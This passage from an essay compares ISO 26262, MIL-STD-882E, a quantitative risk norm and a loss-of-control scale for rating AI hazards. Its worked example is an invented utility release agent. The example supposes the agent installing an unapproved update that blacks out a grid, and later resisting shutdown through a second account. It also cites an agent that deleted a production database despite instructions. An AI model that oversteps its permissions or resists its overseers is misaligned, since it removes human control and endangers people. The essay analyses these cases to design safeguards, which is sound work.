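Feakins and colleagues see the companies' tiers as a possible counterpart to integrity levels, and propose developing industry standards for each hazard within those tiers. As they describe the method, a risk assessment sets the target level, which determines how much the developer has to reduce the risk. The developer then shows how it achieved that reduction. They present the idea as a direction for research and do not supply the levels or the methods.

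The paper also mentions "long-standing reservations" about integrity levels. It criticises a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system. An AI version of ISO's tables would face the same criticism unless somebody revised it often.

For risks that remain, Feakins and colleagues point to a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, a company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement. The company doesn't have to set a failure rate for extinction, but it still has to estimate how much safer each measure would make the system, and AI developers lack the knowledge to do that.

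The main reason to doubt integrity levels for AI is that nobody knows which combination of training methods, tests and monitoring would make a catastrophe ten times less likely. A "level D" label on a frontier model would therefore suggest an assurance that no one could support. The evidence for ISO's software methods is also weak, but carmakers have decades of experience with similar products, and recalls reveal some of their mistakes.

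Required methods can also divert effort from better ones. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a leader of Anthropic's rewrite of the policy welcomes the removal of old requirements that they felt were "distorting our safety efforts".

One argument for explicit duties is that they are useful even when the failure rate is unknown. Outsiders can check whether a company did what its level required, and managers find it harder to drop a listed task when a release date approaches. Anthropic concedes that its flexible approach has a drawback here, because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

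The reply is stronger for some duties than for others. A list of alignment techniques might be obsolete within a year, but an assessor who does not report to the model's developers is useful whichever techniques they choose, and so is a rule that safeguards must be in place before training starts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws of this kind, with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

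An AI integrity level could therefore begin by specifying who reviews the work, when safeguards must be in place, what records the developer keeps and who can stop a release, since these duties do not depend on a particular technique. A colleague's review might be enough for the agent that only suggests appointments, but the hospital would need an outside assessor with the power to delay use of the agent with administrator access. A body outside the companies could revise the list of technical methods every few months. No developer should be able to cite its system's integrity level as evidence that failures are rare.

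## One AI hazard rated under four schemes

A power utility that put an AI agent in charge of its software releases would have to rate the hazards before deciding how much care they needed. It could use the ISO 26262 table, but at least three other schemes would rate the same hazard differently.

### An update that nobody approved

Suppose the agent installs an unapproved change that cuts the electricity supply. The example uses invented facts and numbers:

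- The utility supplies 500,000 people. Several times a day, the agent installs updates to the software that opens and closes the grid's circuit breakers.
- Company rules require a person to approve each update, but the agent's account can install updates without approval.
- The unapproved update opens the breakers. Staff need 2 to 12 hours to close them by hand, and the outage costs about $20 million.
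- Two hundred people use ventilators at home, with batteries that last six hours.
- The agent does not resist when staff block its account.

The agent might have mistaken a message for approval, or decided that a security fix could not wait. Similar things have already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that some hurried fixes for security flaws found by AI have caused outages. Agents also install a lot of software. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, cites Guillermo Rauch of the hosting company Vercel as saying that coding agents trigger more than half of its six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. That count includes previews, which never reach the public.

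### D or B under ISO 26262

The hazard is a power outage, and the most dangerous case is one that outlasts the ventilator batteries. A patient could die, so severity is S3. Patients need their ventilators every day, so exposure is E4.

Controllability depends on how many of the 200 patients would find another source of power within six hours. C1 means that no more than two would fail, and C3 means that more than 20 would. The utility has never had such a long outage, so analysts have to guess:

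| Assumption | Situation | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients can't reach a hospital in time | Ordinary day | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Nearly all patients can | Ordinary day | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Nearly all can, unless a storm blocks the roads | Storm, under 1% of the year | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

An analyst who expects patients to cope rates the hazard B in both kinds of weather, while one who doesn't rates it D. Both views are defensible, and trained raters in Khastgir's workshop differed by even more.

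Van Eikema Hommes criticises this use of exposure and controllability to lower the rating of a severe hazard. One example is a car that takes a tight motorway exit with adaptive cruise control on, fails to slow down and hits the car ahead. The crash is S3, but the situation is only E2, and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 when a driver assistance system is unavailable, so the hazard is rated QM. Van Eikema Hommes finds it unclear what evidence supports the controllability rating, and points out that good evidence would require tests of a design that usually doesn't exist yet. Without valid statistics, the most conservative approach is to rate by severity alone, which would give the utility's hazard a D.

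### When every serious hazard is a D

In cars, the levels separate hazards usefully. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* gives the loss of both rear lights as an example of level A, the loss of the brake lights as B, and an airbag that inflates by mistake as D.

The hazards of a capable agent tend to get high ratings, since an agent that can wait for its chance gets E4 for exposure and one that can defeat attempts to stop it gets C3 for controllability. Only severity can then vary, so S1 gives a rating of B, S2 gives C and S3 gives D.

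The release agent could black out the whole region for half a day. It could also cut off a single hospital, or overload the main transformers until they burned out, leaving the region short of power for months. All three hazards would be rated D, because S3 has no upper limit. If the utility listed 40 hazards and 30 of them were rated D, it could not use the ratings to rank 435 of the 780 pairs.

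A defender of the scheme could reply that an ASIL sets the required rigor and was never meant to rank priorities. A carmaker has to meet level D for every hazard rated D, in any order. That is a good answer for a company with a few such hazards and established methods for handling them. The utility has 30, and many of the methods don't work on a learned model, so it has to decide where to start. It would also be tempted to argue some of the ratings down, because that takes much less effort than meeting level D.

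Extra severity classes for mass deaths and unrecoverable harm would help only with the most severe hazards. They might separate the burnt-out transformers from the rest, but hazards that could kill one or two people would still get the same rating as each other.

### Authority instead of controllability

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, rates software by how severe an accident could be and how much authority the software has. For hardware, it uses the probability of an accident instead of authority.

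The standard has four severity categories:

- *Catastrophic* means a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical* means permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- *Marginal* means lost working days, moderate environmental damage or a loss of at least $100,000.
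- *Negligible* covers anything less.

The blackout costs $20 million, so it is catastrophic even if nobody gets hurt, though in that case it would be S0 under ISO 26262.

Five control categories describe the software's authority. Together with severity, they determine a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
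|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no planned way to detect a problem and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete each command, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
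| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets a *level of rigor*. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

The release agent belongs in category 1, so its index is 1. The utility might object that the agent only installs software and never operates a breaker, but that software controls the breakers. Hochstein (2026) makes a similar point in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, comparing the work of agents that respond to computer failures to the automation of a control system.

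In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a paper for the US Navy, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) think it is probably impossible to complete the code analysis for a learned model. They propose giving the model less authority. The utility could have a separate program hold every update for an hour and block the dangerous ones. That would move the agent to category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard would still be 1. To reach index 2, the utility would need category 3, in which the agent can't complete an installation by itself.

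According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, software that controls dangerous equipment or gives safety-critical information can be rated no safer than category 3 if an error could be catastrophic. An agent that only recommended updates would therefore still have an index of 2, and the engineers would still have to analyse its architecture and design. The paper lists as an open question what such an analysis would involve for a neural network that even its developer barely understands.

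Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, reports that the standard had no guidance on AI and that a criticality matrix for AI was still under development. The cover letter of a draft revision called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". The current version is an amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describe the amendment as a response to a plan for reducing civilian harm and say that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard.

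Giving an AI system less authority does not always reduce risk. Van Eikema Hommes notes that pilots sharing control with semi-autonomous systems have lost track of what the automation was doing, with hazardous results. A utility employee who had to approve 30 updates a day might likewise stop reading them.

MIL-STD-882E handles missing evidence well. If the engineers don't complete the tasks for index 1, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk, and the users' representative must agree before anyone accepts it. The utility therefore could not dismiss the code analysis as a formality, even though the analysis is impossible.

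Under the standard, the regional blackout, the hospital and the transformers would still tie, each with an index of 1. But the standard can distinguish between designs. An agent that can install updates alone gets a different index from one that can't, even when the same model runs both.

### A budget for blackouts

The quantitative risk norm of Warg and colleagues sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, and it can cover quality of service as well as safety. The utility could use three *consequence classes*: outages with no serious injuries or deaths, outages with serious injuries but no deaths, and outages with deaths.

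The *incident types* must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible incident. Dividing outages into those under six hours and those of six hours or more meets both conditions. Other harms the agent could cause, such as a dangerous rise in voltage, would need their own types.

The summation rule is

f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j), for every class j

where f(j,k) is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F(j) is the limit for that consequence. Suppose 1% of short outages and 20% of long ones kill someone. The table uses invented numbers throughout, per year:

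| Incident type | All outages | No serious injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under six hours | 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Six hours or more | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.204 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Limit | | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The agent meets the first two limits but exceeds the limit for deaths. Halving the number of long outages would bring the total for deaths below the limit, to 0.004, whereas halving the short ones would lower it only to 0.005, which is still not below the limit. The utility should therefore work on the long outages first, although they are a tenth as common.

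Each incident type leads to one safety goal. For long outages, the goal would be for the agent to cause fewer than 0.01 a year, or one a century. The goal doesn't specify a method, so the utility could meet it with a better agent, stricter approval or faster repairs.

This is the only one of the four schemes that shows how much a given improvement helps, but it needs the most data. A utility may have records of how past outages affected people, which would help with the percentages, but it has no comparable record of how often an agent causes outages. By the formula in ISO 21448's annex, showing a rate below 0.01 a year with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a long outage. A hundred utilities could collect that much data in three years, but only if their grids, staff and agents were similar enough for the data to be pooled.

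Warg and colleagues admit that explicit limits may seem controversial because they amount to permission to kill and injure a certain number of people, but they argue that existing standards do the same less openly. The utility's limit permits one fatal outage in 200 years. If 100 utilities each stayed within that limit, at 0.004 fatal outages a year, one would still occur somewhere every two and a half years on average. A regulator would therefore also have to decide whether the limit applied to each company or to the whole country.

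### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues developed their scheme to clarify what people mean by loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of AI escaping control, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm, which involves both preventing further harmful actions by the AI and stopping the process it has already started. Repairing harm already done doesn't count, just as stopping a row of falling dominoes doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again.

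They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The blackout is a deviation. Staff can block the agent's account in minutes and close the breakers within 12 hours.

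Both axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, and Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a stand-in for both:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A $20 million blackout scores 50, while bounded loss of control begins at 62, or about $1.4 billion. The scale is logarithmic, so this 12-point gap represents a seventyfold difference in cost. The least costly of the 12 scenarios is $30 billion, so the scheme is designed for events much larger than this blackout.

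Now suppose the agent does resist, using a second account to restore the update whenever staff remove it, and the outage lasts ten days. At the same cost per hour as a 12-hour outage, the damage is $400 million, which scores 58. By cost, this is still a deviation, even though the agent is not easily contained.

The problem comes from using one cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario then gets the same score for persistence as for severity, so the chart can't show a modest harm that is very hard to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that persistence and severity are not always equivalent, but think they are close enough for the 12 scenarios they plotted. The two differ for the release agent.

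The boundary is also a choice. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion threshold that a US government assessment of national risks set for cyberattacks on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and by that threshold the ten-day blackout would be a national-level event.

Stix and colleagues describe their boundaries as inexact and don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, presents the three degrees as a vocabulary for matching laws and emergency responses to the scale of an event. The degrees are better suited to that purpose than to rating one company's hazards.

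### What changes if the agent resists

| Scheme | Inputs | What it can rank | Evidence it needs | Effect of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure, controllability | Hazards, until they reach D | How often situations arise and how well people cope | Controllability becomes C3 |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity, authority of the software | Designs with more or less authority | Analysis of the software, and proof that safeguards are independent | Safeguards the agent can bypass no longer count |
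| Risk norm | Frequencies and consequences | Incident types, by their share of each harm | Incident rates and injury statistics | Past rates become a poor guide |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity, persistence | Scenarios, by rough size | An estimate of the cost | Persistence rises |

During a ten-day blackout, hospitals might run short of generator fuel, and patients could no longer rely on reaching a working hospital. Under ISO 26262, the analyst who chose B would then have to change controllability to C3, which would raise the level to D. An analyst who had already chosen D couldn't record the change, because D is the highest level.

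MIL-STD-882E rates an autonomous agent as if nobody could intervene safely, so the agent's resistance to intervention doesn't change its index. Resistance matters when the utility claims a lower category. If the agent can use its second account to install updates without the approval program, that program isn't an independent safeguard and the agent returns to category 1.

The risk norm could in principle include resistance as another cause of long outages. A 1% chance each year that the agent would resist and cause one would by itself use up the whole allowance of 0.01. But nobody knows whether the chance is 1%, and years of obedience by the agent would not be enough to find out.

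### What the utility should do

The utility's most urgent task is to remove the agent's ability to install updates on its own. Under MIL-STD-882E, this is the only way to improve the index without making the accident less severe. The standard also ranks types of protection from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, design changes, engineered safeguards, warnings, and finally procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures alone when an accident could be catastrophic, and the company's approval rule, which the agent ignored, is a procedure.

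Stix and colleagues also recommend limiting an agent's permissions, but they would first ask whether an agent should do this job at all, since a power grid is critical infrastructure. If the utility went ahead, they would have it check how a failure could spread to other systems, such as water supply or telephones, and prepare an emergency plan.

ISO 26262 gives more detail about how to build the safeguard. The utility could write a conventional program that installs an update only if a person has signed it, develop that program to level D, and treat the agent as QM. If the utility accepted the B rating, it could develop the program less rigorously. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) recommends a similar combination for military projects, because the military standard gives little guidance on which measures suit each level of risk.

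People can also approve a bad update, so the utility would still have to prepare for blackouts. The risk norm is most useful here because it puts preventing long outages ahead of preventing short ones. Staff could practise closing the breakers by hand until they could reliably do it in under six hours. The utility could also give the 200 patients larger batteries, which would reduce the share of long outages that kill someone, whatever the cause.
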